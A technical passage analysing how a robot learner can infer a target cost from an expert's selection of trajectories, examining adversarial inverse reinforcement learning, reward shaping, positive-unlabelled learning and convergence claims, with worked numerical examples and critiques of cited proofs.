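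Shaping never changes which policy is best, even in a new environment, as long as the cost depends on the state the robot actually reaches. The cost c(s, a) in the 2019 method depends only on the current state and the action, so this guarantee can fail. Suppose the two rooms swap places, so that left now leads to the hall. The true cost is 1 + 1 = 2 for going left and 2 + 3 = 5 for going right. A learner that had stored the middle set of costs by state and action would calculate 3 + 1 = 4 for left and 2 + 1 = 3 for right. It would therefore choose the worse route, an error that no selection of complete runs in the old building could have revealed.

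An expert who selected from short clips of different lengths, rather than only whole runs, could reveal where in a run the cost arises. For a similar setting, Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between fragments of any length, down to single steps, determine the reward of every step that can occur, provided the comparisons follow the exponential law.

### Why noisy choices can reveal more

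Theorem 3.9 narrows down the cost function more than Theorem 3.11 does, even though it assumes people make mistakes. Suppose one pair of runs has costs 1 and 2, and another has costs 1 and 10. A person who never errs always chooses the cheaper run, so their choices don't show which pair has the larger gap in cost. A person who follows the exponential law chooses the cheaper run 73 per cent of the time in the first pair and 99.99 per cent in the second, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of the gap.

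The same holds for selection. An expert who keeps every run below a fixed cost reveals only which side of that threshold each run falls on. An expert who always keeps the best three runs in the pool reveals more, because over many different pools almost any two runs will at some point be separated, with one kept and the other rejected. The learner then obtains nearly the whole order of the runs, but not how much they differ in cost. To learn those differences, it needs an expert whose choices vary randomly according to a known law.

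Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of error don't reveal gaps and that their argument assumes unlimited data. The data assumption matters when gaps are large. Under the exponential law, an expert choosing between costs of 1 and 10 would make about one mistake in 8,100 choices, so a few hundred choices would show only that the gap is large.

Systematic errors can be informative too. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one is. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward. But the learner has to know about the optimism to interpret this choice correctly.

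Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat both noisy and noiseless feedback as constraints on the reward. If people follow the exponential law, a known choice frequency gives an equation that the totals of the two runs must satisfy, while a plain preference gives only an inequality. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the *feasible set*. Lazzati and Metelli choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss over this set, whereas most existing methods pick an arbitrary member and treat it as the truth. They use the size of this worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is for the task at hand.

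Their approach can be applied to the robot choosing between the diagonal and risky policies. Suppose that only the original and the stretched cost remain possible. The diagonal policy costs at most 0.42 more than the better option, while the risky policy may cost 1.5 more, so the diagonal policy is the robust choice if the robot must commit to one. If only the order is known, some feasible costs make the potential loss arbitrarily large. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by assuming that the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, which adds knowledge about the expert's scale.

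### From the hidden cost to the target cost

Under the relative rule, the learner can infer only the hidden cost C_h from acceptance probabilities, so it has to add C_i to obtain C_tar. Any error in C_i becomes an equal error in C_tar, and further selections from the same pool can't correct it. Suppose the learner underestimates the frequency of sideways runs relative to the others by a factor of two. Its C_i and C_tar for sideways runs are then both too high by log 2 ≈ 0.69, and it concludes that the expert wants 12 forward runs for every sideways run when the expert wants six.

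The learner can calculate how likely its own policy was to choose each action. Where actions have predictable results, this gives C_i for every run in the pool, up to a constant. The danger comes from using a fitted estimate of c_i instead, especially in states with little data. The learner can also avoid the addition, because under the relative rule the kept runs already follow the target distribution, but it then has to fit that distribution to the kept runs alone.

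The addition is correct only if the expert follows the relative rule. Under the cost-only rule, acceptance probabilities reveal C_tar directly, and the same data mean the expert wants 15 forward runs for every sideways one.

### When the dropped runs are missing

A learner might also receive kept runs with no record of the rest. Suppose 10 per cent of the kept runs are sideways, 30 per cent diagonal and 60 per cent forward. They could come from the robot in the example, with the acceptance probabilities above. They could just as well come from a robot that goes in all three directions equally often, if the expert keeps a sixth of the sideways runs, half of the diagonal ones and all the forward ones. Or the robot may already behave as the expert wants, and the expert kept everything.

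A learner that knows the pool's distribution can resolve this by dividing each kind of run's share of the folder by its share of the pool. In the example, this gives 0.2, 1 and 3, which are proportional to the acceptance probabilities. The overall acceptance rate remains unknown, but it is absorbed into the additive constant that the learner could not determine anyway. In the 2019 method, the learner generates the pool itself, so with unlimited data it would not need a record of the dropped runs.

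The cost is hard to infer from a folder when the distribution of the pool it came from is unknown. Statisticians study a closely related problem with *truncated* data, where they see a data point only if it falls inside an unknown *survival set*. This corresponds to an expert with a strict cut-off. *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2018) proves that if the set can have any shape, even infinitely many truncated samples from a single normal distribution don't guarantee an accurate estimate of that distribution. Even if half the distribution's probability lies in the survival set, the estimated probability of some event may be wrong by 0.25. An intricate set can imitate a gradual selection rule, because it can remove finely scattered points more densely in one region than in another.

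*Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation* (Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2019) gave the first general positive result. It assumes that the original distribution is normal, that at least a known share of it survives, and that the survival set belongs to a family with limited *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of points that sets in the family can divide into inside and outside in every possible way. For each guess at the normal distribution, the method finds the least probable set in the family that contains all the observed points, then compares the guesses. The number of samples it needs is the sum of a term proportional to the VC dimension and a term that grows with the square of the number of variables.

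The computation can still be very slow. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Learning Truncated Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a broad class of algorithms, the amount of computation must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even for some fairly simple families of sets. *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2024) gives fast algorithms for two special cases, where the survival set is a box or everything on one side of a flat boundary.

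Lee and colleagues also went beyond normal distributions to *exponential families*, whose densities are proportional to exp(θ · t(x)), where t(x) is a list of features and θ their weights. The maximum entropy model of trajectories has this form when the cost is a weighted sum of features, so their result comes close to covering this problem, but it requires strong conditions. The learner must know which family the distribution belongs to, a constant share of the samples, such as 1 per cent, must be kept, and the density must be *log-concave*, which rules out more than one separate peak. Runs of a robot that goes either forward or backward form two clusters, so they violate the last condition.

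More recent work requires less knowledge of the underlying distribution. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) studies data that are kept or lost depending on a single outcome, such as an earnings study that included only people with incomes below a threshold. Its method estimates the weights when the outcome is a weighted sum of features plus normal noise and the outcomes that are kept form a limited number of intervals. The features need not follow any particular distribution, but extreme values must be rare. A minimum share of the data must also be kept, and those data must vary in every combination of features. These last two conditions are unavoidable. An expert who selects runs by one measured number, such as distance covered, could fit this setting.

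*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) replaces assumptions about the distribution's form with samples from a *reference distribution*. Any region that is improbable under the reference distribution must also be improbable under the true one. A learner that sees only kept points can't in general find even a straight line that separates them from the dropped ones. If it also has the reference samples, it can learn any family of sets with a finite VC dimension. The method looks for a set that contains nearly all the kept points and as few reference points as possible, then repeats the search in regions where the first answer may be unreliable.

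The reference distribution doesn't have to equal the true one, so it could come from a robot similar to the one that produced the folder or from a later version of the learner's own policy. If the expert has a strict cut-off, this recovers the boundary between kept and dropped runs. The learner then knows which runs cost less than the expert's limit, but not how much less.

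## Fitting a cost to the kept trajectories

After each selection, the learner has to derive a cost function from the kept runs, along with a policy that can produce more runs like them. Jing and colleagues do both at once by adapting the *generative adversarial network*, which trains two programs against each other.

### A generator and a discriminator

The *generator* produces samples, and the *discriminator* is a classifier that estimates the probability that a sample is real data rather than the generator's output. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and changing the generator so that the discriminator more often classifies the generator's samples as real. In the 2019 method, the kept runs are the real data and the learner's policy is the generator.

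Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated samples, which follow distributions p and q. The most accurate discriminator possible then outputs

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The three-run robot, for example, goes forward 20 per cent of the time, while 60 per cent of the kept runs go forward. The best discriminator gives a forward run a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 of being a kept run, and a sideways run 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17. Once the generator matches the kept runs, every probability is 0.5 and the discriminator no longer distinguishes good runs from bad.

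Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, found a way to retain a cost after that point. It is usually hard to calculate how likely an image generator is to produce a given picture, but the calculation is easy for a policy. With q known, the discriminator only has to estimate p, and Finn and colleagues give p the exponential form from maximum entropy IRL:

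D(τ) = (exp(−C(τ)) / Z) / (exp(−C(τ)) / Z + q(τ))

Training adjusts C and Z. Whatever the generator does, the discriminator is most accurate when exp(−C(τ))/Z equals the distribution of the real runs, so the cost can be recovered from the trained discriminator. The widely used method *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) doesn't restrict the form of the discriminator. Its users can't recover a cost from the discriminator, so they discard it and keep the policy.

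The same paper proves that this version is equivalent to *guided cost learning*, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced earlier in 2016. Guided cost learning fits the cost that makes the demonstrated runs most probable, which means minimising their average cost plus log Z. The log Z term prevents the trivial answer of a low cost for everything, since Z grows when costs fall. Z is a sum over every possible run, which is too many to list, so the method estimates it by drawing runs from a policy q and averaging exp(−C(τ))/q(τ). Dividing by q(τ) corrects for how often the policy produces each run. The estimate is unreliable if q rarely produces low-cost runs, so the method also trains q to produce them, by minimising its average cost minus its entropy. In the adversarial version, training the discriminator fits the cost and estimates Z, while training the generator improves q.

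### The fitting step

The proof of equivalence concerns whole runs. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built that version and found it ineffective on all but the simplest of four tasks, because a discriminator that judges whole runs overfits easily. Jing and colleagues use a discriminator that judges one step at a time:

D(s, a) = (exp(−c(s, a)) / Z) / (exp(−c(s, a)) / Z + G(s, a))

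Here G(s, a) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. Dividing D by 1 − D leaves exp(−c(s, a)) / (Z × G(s, a)). Taking logarithms and rearranging, with D and G short for D(s, a) and G(s, a), gives an estimate of the cost:

c(s, a) + log Z = log(1 − D) − log D − log G

If each run of the three-run robot counts as a single step, the forward run has D = 0.75 and G = 0.2. Its estimated cost is then log 0.25 − log 0.75 − log 0.2 ≈ 0.51, which equals −log 0.6, the target cost of a forward run with Z set to 1.

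The method then improves the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, by minimising

L(π) = average of [log(1 − D(s, a)) − log D(s, a)] + H(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(a | s).

Two theorems link this procedure to guided cost learning. According to Theorem 1, minimising the generator's loss, the average of log(1 − D) − log D, also minimises the KL divergence of the policy's runs from exp(−C)/Z. According to Theorem 2, minimising the discriminator's loss also minimises the loss that guided cost learning uses to fit the cost. If both hold, training ends with the cost that best explains the kept runs and a policy that reproduces their distribution.

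The loss in Theorem 1, however, doesn't contain the term H(π), and a short calculation that isn't in the paper shows the effect of leaving it out. Substituting the formula for D turns log(1 − D) − log D into c + log Z + log π. The average of this expression over the policy's trajectories is the policy's average cost minus its entropy, plus a constant, so minimizing it favours variety as well as low cost. Adding H(π) cancels the entropy and leaves only the average cost and the constant.

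For the three-run robot, the kept mix has an average cost of 0.90 and an entropy of 0.90, while always going forward has a cost of 0.51 and no entropy. The loss in Theorem 1 is 0 for the mix and 0.51 for always going forward, so it correctly ranks the mix as better. The published update compares only the average costs, 0.90 and 0.51, so it favours always going forward. A program that followed this update exactly would learn the lowest-cost behaviour instead of the distribution of kept trajectories. Tests that measure only average cost wouldn't reveal the problem, because a policy without variety does well on them.

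The proof of Theorem 2 also has a gap. It moves a sum over steps inside a logarithm, which changes the result. If D is 0.5 at each of two steps, the values of −log D add up to 1.39, but −log of the sum of the D values is 0. Fu and colleagues give a sounder argument for a discriminator of the same form. They show that training it follows the gradient of the maximum entropy objective whenever the policy is already optimal for the current cost. Their policy update keeps the entropy term, so a policy that matches the expert's is a stable end point.

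### What the fitted cost contains

Jing and colleagues call their estimate an unbiased cost function because, they say, it differs from the accurate cost only by the constant log Z. That claim fails at the end of training, when the policy matches the kept runs. D is then 0.5 everywhere, so the first two terms of the estimate cancel and only −log π(a | s) remains. Fu and colleagues derive the same result in terms of reward, where the discriminator recovers log π(a | s). This is the *advantage* of the action, or how much better it is than the policy's typical behaviour in that state, counting everything that follows.

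The delivery robot from the previous section shows the difference. Its route through the kitchen costs 1 more than its route through the hall, so under the exponential model it turns left towards the kitchen 27 per cent of the time and right towards the hall 73 per cent. Each room has only one way onward, so the robot then takes it with probability 1.

| Step | True cost | Fitted cost, −log π |
|---|---|---|
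| Left, door to kitchen | 1 | 1.31 |
| Kitchen to charger | 3 | 0 |
| Right, door to hall | 2 | 0.31 |
| Hall to charger | 1 | 0 |

The totals for the two routes still differ by 1, so the fitted cost compares complete runs in this building correctly. But it is a form of potential shaping that moves all the later costs to the door, so it fails the same way as the shaped costs in the previous section. If the two rooms swap places, the robot still goes right, even though that route is now worse.

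Fu and colleagues tested this kind of failure by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, policies trained on a reward that depended on state and action did only slightly better than random behaviour once the transitions changed. In a maze, a moving point learned to go around a wall on the left, and they then changed the wall so that the point had to go around on the right. Rewards based on state and action encouraged the point to take the old path, which was now blocked.

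In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the experimenters then disabled and shrank its two front legs. The policy that GAIL had learned on the original ant scored an average of −58.8 on the altered one, which failed to move forward.

Their remedy is to let the reward depend only on the state. In place of a single function of state and action, the discriminator contains

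g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is the reward the learner keeps and h absorbs the shaping. If actions have certain outcomes and the true reward also depends only on the state, g equals the true reward up to a constant. With this version, the point consistently reached its goal in the altered maze. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3, while an ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The learned reward was therefore useful but far from perfect.

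Restricting the cost to states rules out any cost for the action itself, such as the energy a torque uses. On the half-cheetah task with no change of environment, the state-only version scored 892 and the version with actions scored 1,840. The 2019 method uses costs based on both state and action. This doesn't prevent it from finding a good policy for the target task in the environment where the expert made the selections, but it weakens the claim that the method has learned the target cost itself.

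### When the state-only remedy works

A state-only reward can still contain shaping in some environments. Fu and colleagues exclude these environments with a *decomposability condition*, which requires chains of links to connect all states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state. Fu and colleagues also prove that a reward must depend only on the state to give the right policy under every possible change in the transitions.

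Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this condition too restrictive and hard to check. They replace it with a condition on the matrix P, which holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy. P minus the identity matrix must have rank one less than the number of states. This holds unless the environment contains two or more separate regions that the agent never leaves once inside, and they prove that large random matrices almost always satisfy it. They conclude that the poor transfer reported in several studies comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm, and recommend one algorithm for learning the reward and another for using it in the new environment.

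A counterexample that isn't in their paper suggests that the rank condition is too weak. In it, a robot has to move back and forth between two rooms, switching at every step. P minus the identity has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so its rank is 1 and the condition holds. If the reward is lowered by 1 in room A and raised by 1 in room B, the change can't be detected from the robot's behaviour, because the robot has no choices. But in a new environment where it can stay where it is, the altered reward gives it a reason to remain in room B. The original decomposability condition correctly excludes this case, because no state leads to both rooms.

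Random matrices are also a poor model of a robot, because a robot can only move to nearby states. The recommendation about algorithms may still be useful, but testing a learned cost in the new environment is safer than relying on the rank condition.

### When runs can end early

The argument that log Z is harmless because it is constant also depends on run length. Adding log Z to every step adds T × log Z to the total for a run of T steps. If all runs have the same length, every total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. The next table uses invented costs for a robot that can fall over, finish its task directly or wander before finishing.

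| Run | Steps | True cost | With 0.5 added per step | With 0.5 subtracted per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls over | 2 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Finishes directly | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Wanders, then finishes | 30 | 9 | 24 | −6 |

Finishing directly has the lowest true cost. Adding a positive constant to the cost of each step gives falling over the lowest total cost, because it ends the run soonest, while adding a negative constant gives wandering the lowest total.

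The sum of −log π over a run is minus the logarithm of the probability of all its actions. At a perfect fit, if the actions have deterministic outcomes, this sum equals C(τ) + log Z, with log Z counted once for the whole run. The totals are then correct for runs of any length, provided the policy update includes the entropy term.

The published update cancels that term, which brings back a bias toward shorter or longer runs. With a finite set of actions, −log π is never negative, so an extra step never lowers the cost. With continuous actions, π is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so −log π can be negative. For a normally distributed torque with a standard deviation of 1, −log π averages 1.42 per step. Measuring the same torque in units ten times larger reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and the average to −0.88. A change of units could therefore turn an incentive to end the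 run into an incentive to prolong it.

GAIL can have similar biases, which Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, traced to the choice of reward. One common choice, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so an agent can collect more reward by prolonging the run. They consider an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of 1 for each expert action and 0 for any other. An agent could stop just short of the goal and alternate between other actions and expert ones forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop gives a total discounted reward of about 50, while the final step to the goal gives 1. Looping gives more reward than finishing for any discount factor above about 0.62.

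The other common choice, log D, is never positive, so it rewards ending the run by any means. In the simplest grid world tested, a run could end only at the goal, and agents learned to reach it even when the experimenters fixed D at 0.5, which removed all information about the expert. Success in such an environment is therefore not evidence that a learner has inferred a cost. In worlds where a run could also end at a wrong door or in lava, agents with this reward settled on poor policies.

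Jena and colleagues recommend log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative and is zero when D is 0.5. This is the negative of the loss in Theorem 1, so removing H(π) from the policy update of the 2019 method would restore variety and remove this source of bias. Discriminator-Actor-Critic instead learns a separate reward for the state after a run ends, but it did poorly in Jena and colleagues' tests when runs could end in both good and bad ways, because it treats all endings alike.

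### Comparing kept runs with dropped ones

The adversarial discriminator compares kept runs with new ones from the policy, so it makes little use of the expert's rejections. A more direct approach, which Jing and colleagues don't try, is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether the expert will keep a run. If A(τ) is the predicted acceptance probability and the expert follows the exponential rule, then

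−log A(τ) = C_h(τ) + constant

The learner can obtain a cost for each step by writing C_h(τ) as a sum of step costs c_h(s, a) and fitting those costs to the kept and dropped marks. This requires no generator, adversarial training or estimate of Z. It also doesn't add an unknown constant at each step, because the sum covers the whole trajectory.

The cost has to be computed from the logarithm of A, the probability that the expert keeps a trajectory. Many classifiers calculate the *log-odds*, log(A/(1 − A)), as an intermediate value, but using it would give the wrong cost. Suppose the expert keeps 1 in 30 sideways runs, 1 in 6 diagonal runs and half of the forward runs. The negative log-probabilities are 3.40, 1.79 and 0.69, so the correct gap in cost between a sideways run and a forward run is 2.71. Using log-odds would give a gap of 3.37. The error is small only when the expert rejects nearly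 everything.

A bigger weakness is the small amount of data. Each run provides only one mark, even if it contains a thousand steps, and the marks that matter most may be rare. In the earlier pool of 30 runs, the expert keeps each of the 15 sideways runs with probability 1/15, so there is a 36 per cent chance that the expert keeps none of them. In that case, a classifier that fitted the marks exactly would give sideways runs an infinite cost. Pooling similar runs or penalising extreme predictions would reduce this problem. The classifier also has little information about behaviour outside the pool, and a policy trained on its cost may drift towards such behaviour.

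Both approaches depend on the selection rule. Under the relative rule, the adversarial fit estimates the target cost from the distribution of the kept runs, while the classifier estimates the hidden cost. The classifier is the more natural choice under the cost-only rule, because −log A(τ) is then the target cost. The classifier's probabilities can also be checked against the expert's later choices.

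### When there is no record of the dropped runs

If the dropped runs are missing, a learner can still train the classifier using the kept runs and an unmarked sample from the same pool. Treating the unmarked runs as rejections would be a mistake, since some are as good as the kept ones. *Positive-unlabelled learning* corrects for this. If η is the share of runs in the pool that the expert keeps, then

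(1 − η) × error on dropped runs = error on unmarked runs − η × error on kept runs

Each error here is the average loss when "dropped" is treated as the right answer. For example, suppose 30 per cent of the unmarked runs are kept ones (η = 0.3), and a classifier predicts "kept" for 40 per cent of the unmarked runs and 90 per cent of the known kept ones. Kept runs account for 27 of those 40 percentage points (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27). The other 13 must come from dropped runs, which make up 70 per cent of the pool. Without any runs marked as dropped, the learner can therefore work out that the classifier misclassifies about 19 per cent of them (13/70).

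Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, applied this idea to GAIL. They argue that an agent's runs include both successes and failures, and that the share of successes grows as the agent improves. A discriminator that treats every run as a failure eventually has to rely on irrelevant details to tell the agent from the expert. They also stop the estimated error on failures from falling much below zero, which can otherwise happen with a flexible neural network.

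In the tests, the discriminators classified camera images. All versions came close to the expert on a simple walking task. When a simulated arm had to lift a banana-shaped object, the corrected version learned faster than a well-tuned GAIL and reached near-expert performance. GAIL's discriminator became less and less likely to recognise expert runs not used in training, while the corrected one still recognised them all.

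The method is sensitive to η. On the lifting task, the discriminator classified almost everything as failure when η was too low and everything as success when it was too high. Xu and Denil found that 0.5 worked best and kept it fixed, though they acknowledge that the true share changes during training. Expert selection makes η easier to set. If "positive" means "kept", η is the number of kept runs divided by the number shown, and the learner may know that ratio even if nobody recorded which runs the expert dropped.

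Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, studied a situation close to one where an expert selects which trajectories to keep. They took 8,000 recorded runs for each of four simulated robot-arm tasks, about a quarter of them successful. They marked a random sixteenth of the successes as good, between 161 and 298 runs per task, and left all the other runs unmarked. Their program learned a reward from both groups, used it to label all the runs, and trained a policy on the labeled runs without generating new ones. The table gives average scores on two of the tasks.

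| Method | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate only the good runs | 181 | 129 |
| Imitate all runs | 103 | 210 |
| Learned reward, no correction | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward, positive-unlabelled correction | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

On sliding, using the learned reward worked less well than imitating the good runs until the program included the correction. The stacking results show that runs outside the good set can also contain useful behaviour, which training only on the good set misses. But the good runs in this study passed a fixed test of success, so the results don't show how well the method would recover the gradual differences in cost behind a noisy expert's choices.

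### Imitating the kept runs directly

The simplest option is to train the policy to make the kept trajectories more probable, without fitting a cost function. This is behaviour cloning on a filtered set, a common way to train language models. A model writes several answers to each question, a person or program marks the good ones, and the model trains on those.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived what this procedure optimises when an answer is either right or wrong. If the program samples until it has a set number of correct answers and trains on them, each update follows, on average, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer. With a fixed number of attempts per question, the objective is close to this logarithm. Raising the probability from 1 to 2 per cent then counts as much as raising it from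 50 to 100 per cent, so the method emphasises hard questions more than maximising the average success rate would. If the model never produces a correct answer, it has nothing to learn from, which is another form of the support condition.

Discarding the bad answers makes training stable but wastes information. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) used an eight-billion-parameter model to generate 16 answers to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems. Training only on the correct answers gave substantially lower accuracy on new problems than training on all of them. The wrong answers need careful handling because training can keep lowering their probability without limit. When the researchers used them without a safeguard, the model improved at first and then produced mostly unusable text. Their method reduces the weight of a wrong answer as the model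 becomes less likely to give it. Accuracy was highest when correct answers had 10 to 20 per cent of the total weight.

A robot need not avoid everything an expert drops. The mathematics problems had definite answers, and the aim was to get as many right as possible. The 2019 method is meant to match a distribution, and an expert who follows the exponential rule drops some good runs by chance. In the three-run example, the expert drops two-thirds of the diagonal runs, yet wants 30 per cent of future runs to be diagonal. Under the relative rule, the kept runs already have the right proportions, and an extra penalty on the dropped runs would distort those proportions.

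Imitation can also damage abilities that the kept examples don't exercise. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained two language models on a fixed set of long mathematical solutions that the models hadn't generated. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average mathematics score from 20.1 to 36.8 but cut the instruction-following score from 78.1 to 33.5. The variety of its output also fell sharply after each pass through the data. When Zhu and colleagues limited how far each update could raise the probability of a word, the model scored 35.9 in mathematics and 69.8 in instruction following. A similar limit might help a robot that trains repeatedly on small kept sets, though they didn't test this.

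The practical reason to prefer adversarial training to direct imitation is that the policy can learn to recover from its mistakes. Finn and colleagues point out that a cloned policy's small mistakes can take it to states that the training data don't cover, where it makes larger ones. Adversarial training exposes the policy to the consequences of its own actions. It also produces an explicit cost, but at the end of successful training this cost is −log π(a | s), which a learner can calculate from any policy, including one it obtained by imitation. To gain a cost that contains more information than the policy, the learner needs a restriction such as the state-only reward, or information from the expert's rejections.

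## Repeating the selection and deciding when to stop

Once the policy reproduces the kept runs, it can supply a fresh pool and the expert can select again. Jing and colleagues set out the full loop as their Algorithm 1. The demonstrations of the basic task serve as the first kept set, and every round then follows the same steps:

1. Train the generator and discriminator until the policy reproduces the latest kept set.
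2. Generate a new candidate pool from the policy.
3. Let the expert keep some runs and drop the others, up to a limit of half the pool.
4. Return a random share β of the dropped runs to the kept set.
5. Stop if the expert dropped less than a share ε of the pool, or if the loop has reached its maximum number of rounds. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Each round starts from the previous round's networks, which saves training time and, according to Jing and colleagues, doesn't change the results. The method outputs the policy from step 1 of the last round, so the final selection is used only to decide whether to stop.

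In *Adversarial Task Transfer from Preference*, the first version of the preprint, Ma, Jing and colleagues (2018) explain that they added the limit on dropping and the return of dropped runs because both made early experiments more stable. They set ε to 0.2 for the two simpler transfer tasks and 0.1 for the two harder ones.

### Why one round is not enough

After one ideal selection, the kept runs already follow p_tar, but there may be too few of them to train on, as with the 100-step robot, where M is about 13,800.

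Spreading the change over several rounds requires far fewer runs. Suppose a more lenient expert moves the distribution only part of the way each time and reaches the target after ten rounds. The ratios for the run of 100 forward steps multiply from round to round, so the ten values of M only have to multiply to 13,800. Each can be about 2.6, which lets the expert keep more than a third of every pool. The learner replaces the dropped runs with new ones that resemble those kept, so a very rare run becomes steadily more common before the expert has to find it. However, the learner must fit the kept set accurately ten times, and any error in one fit carries over into the next pool.

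The limit on dropping runs forces this gradual change. If at least half the pool survives, no type of run can more than double its share in one round, whatever rule the expert follows. The three-run robot goes forward 20 per cent of the time and should do so 60 per cent of the time, so it needs at least two rounds. The 100-step robot needs at least 14 rounds, since 2¹³ is less than 13,800 and 2¹⁴ is more.

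Returning dropped runs slows the change further. If an expert keeps a run with probability a, the run ends up in the kept set with probability β + (1 − β)a. Under the relative rule, a is p_tar/(M × p_i), and multiplying by p_i gives

kept distribution ∝ β × p_i + ((1 − β)/M) × p_tar

This is a mixture of the current distribution and the target. The target share can only grow, so the loop still converges to p_tar. For the three-run robot, suppose that returning a random quarter of the dropped runs also satisfies the limit on dropping. Forward runs then make up 40 per cent of the kept set after one round, 53 per cent after two and 58 per cent after three.

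The returned runs probably also protect against losing a kind of run by chance. In the earlier pool of 30, the expert wanted 10 per cent of runs to go sideways, but there was a 36 per cent chance that no sideways run survived. A policy fitted to a set without sideways runs might stop producing them, and later selections could not bring them back.

### What Proposition 1 guarantees

Jing and colleagues argue for convergence using Proposition 1, which states that each selection lowers the average hidden cost. They only sketch a proof, which relies on a linear expansion of the cost, but there is a short exact proof.

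Write X for −C_h(τ), so that the expert keeps a run with probability proportional to exp(X). The average of X over the kept runs is then the average of X × exp(X) over the pool, divided by the average of exp(X). Subtracting the average of X over the pool gives the improvement:

improvement = Cov(X, exp(X)) / average of exp(X)

The covariance cannot be negative, because exp(X) rises with X. If two independently drawn runs have values X and X′, the product (X − X′) × (exp(X) − exp(X′)) is never negative, since both factors have the same sign, and its average is twice the covariance. The improvement is zero only when every run in the pool has the same hidden cost.

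In the three-run example, the average hidden cost falls from 0.59 in the pool to −0.50 among the kept runs. The guarantee is about averages over the expert's random choices, so in a single small selection the kept runs can still have a higher average cost than the pool. Given one sideways and one diagonal run, the expert keeps only the sideways run, which has the higher hidden cost, about 4 per cent of the time.

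The proposition does not cover the target cost, which is the cost the expert cares about. The hidden cost is the target cost minus the basic task's cost, so a run can have a low hidden cost because its basic-task cost is very high rather than because its target cost is low.

### Testing the convergence claim

From Proposition 1, Jing and colleagues go on to define a sequence of distributions in which each one comes from the last by

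p_{i+1}(τ) ∝ p_i(τ) × exp(−C_h(τ))

and they conclude that the sequence converges to p_tar. Whether it does depends on whether C_h changes from round to round.

Suppose first that C_h is always C_tar − C_b, as under the fixed-gap rule. Each round multiplies by the same factor, so after k rounds

p_k ∝ p_0 × exp(−k × C_h) = exp(−(C_b + k × (C_tar − C_b)))

With k = 1 the exponent is −C_tar, and the distribution is exactly p_tar. With k = 2 it is −(2C_tar − C_b), which favours runs for doing badly at the basic task. The sequence therefore reaches the target at k = 1 and then continues past it. The update leaves a distribution unchanged only if C_h is the same for every run the distribution can produce. Since the exponential form gives every run some probability, p_tar is a fixed point only if C_tar and C_b differ by a constant, in which case the basic and target tasks are the same.

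The hidden cost can rank two runs in the opposite order from both the basic task and the target task. Suppose run A has a cost of 0 under the basic task and 1 under the target task, while run B has costs of 5 and 2. A has the lower cost under both tasks, but the hidden cost, which is the target cost minus the basic cost, is 1 for A and −3 for B.

| Selections so far | Share of B, fixed-gap rule | Average target cost, fixed-gap rule | Share of B, relative rule | Share of B, cost-only rule |
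|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 1.01 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 1.27 | 0.269 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 1.95 | 0.269 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 2.00 | 0.269 | 0.0003 |

Under the fixed-gap rule, the average hidden cost falls with each selection, from 0.97 to −3.00, as Proposition 1 guarantees. But the average target cost nearly doubles, and the learner eventually chooses the worse run almost every time. Even the first selection, which produces exactly the target distribution p_tar, raises the target cost. This is because the learner initially chose A more than 99 per cent of the time, while A has a probability of only 73 per cent under p_tar.

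The relative rule recomputes C_h after each round. Once the learner follows p_tar, the hidden cost is the same for every run, further selections change nothing, and the convergence claim holds. The cost-only rule does not converge to p_tar. After k rounds it gives exp(−(C_b + k × C_tar)), which concentrates on the run with the lowest target cost, here A. That is a good outcome for anyone who wants the lowest-cost behaviour.

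The confusion may date from the first version of the preprint, where Ma and colleagues define the hidden cost as C_tar − C_b throughout. The conference paper defines it as C_tar − C_i instead, but its convergence argument still has exp(−C_h − C_b)/Z as the target and starts from p_b, which fits only the older definition.

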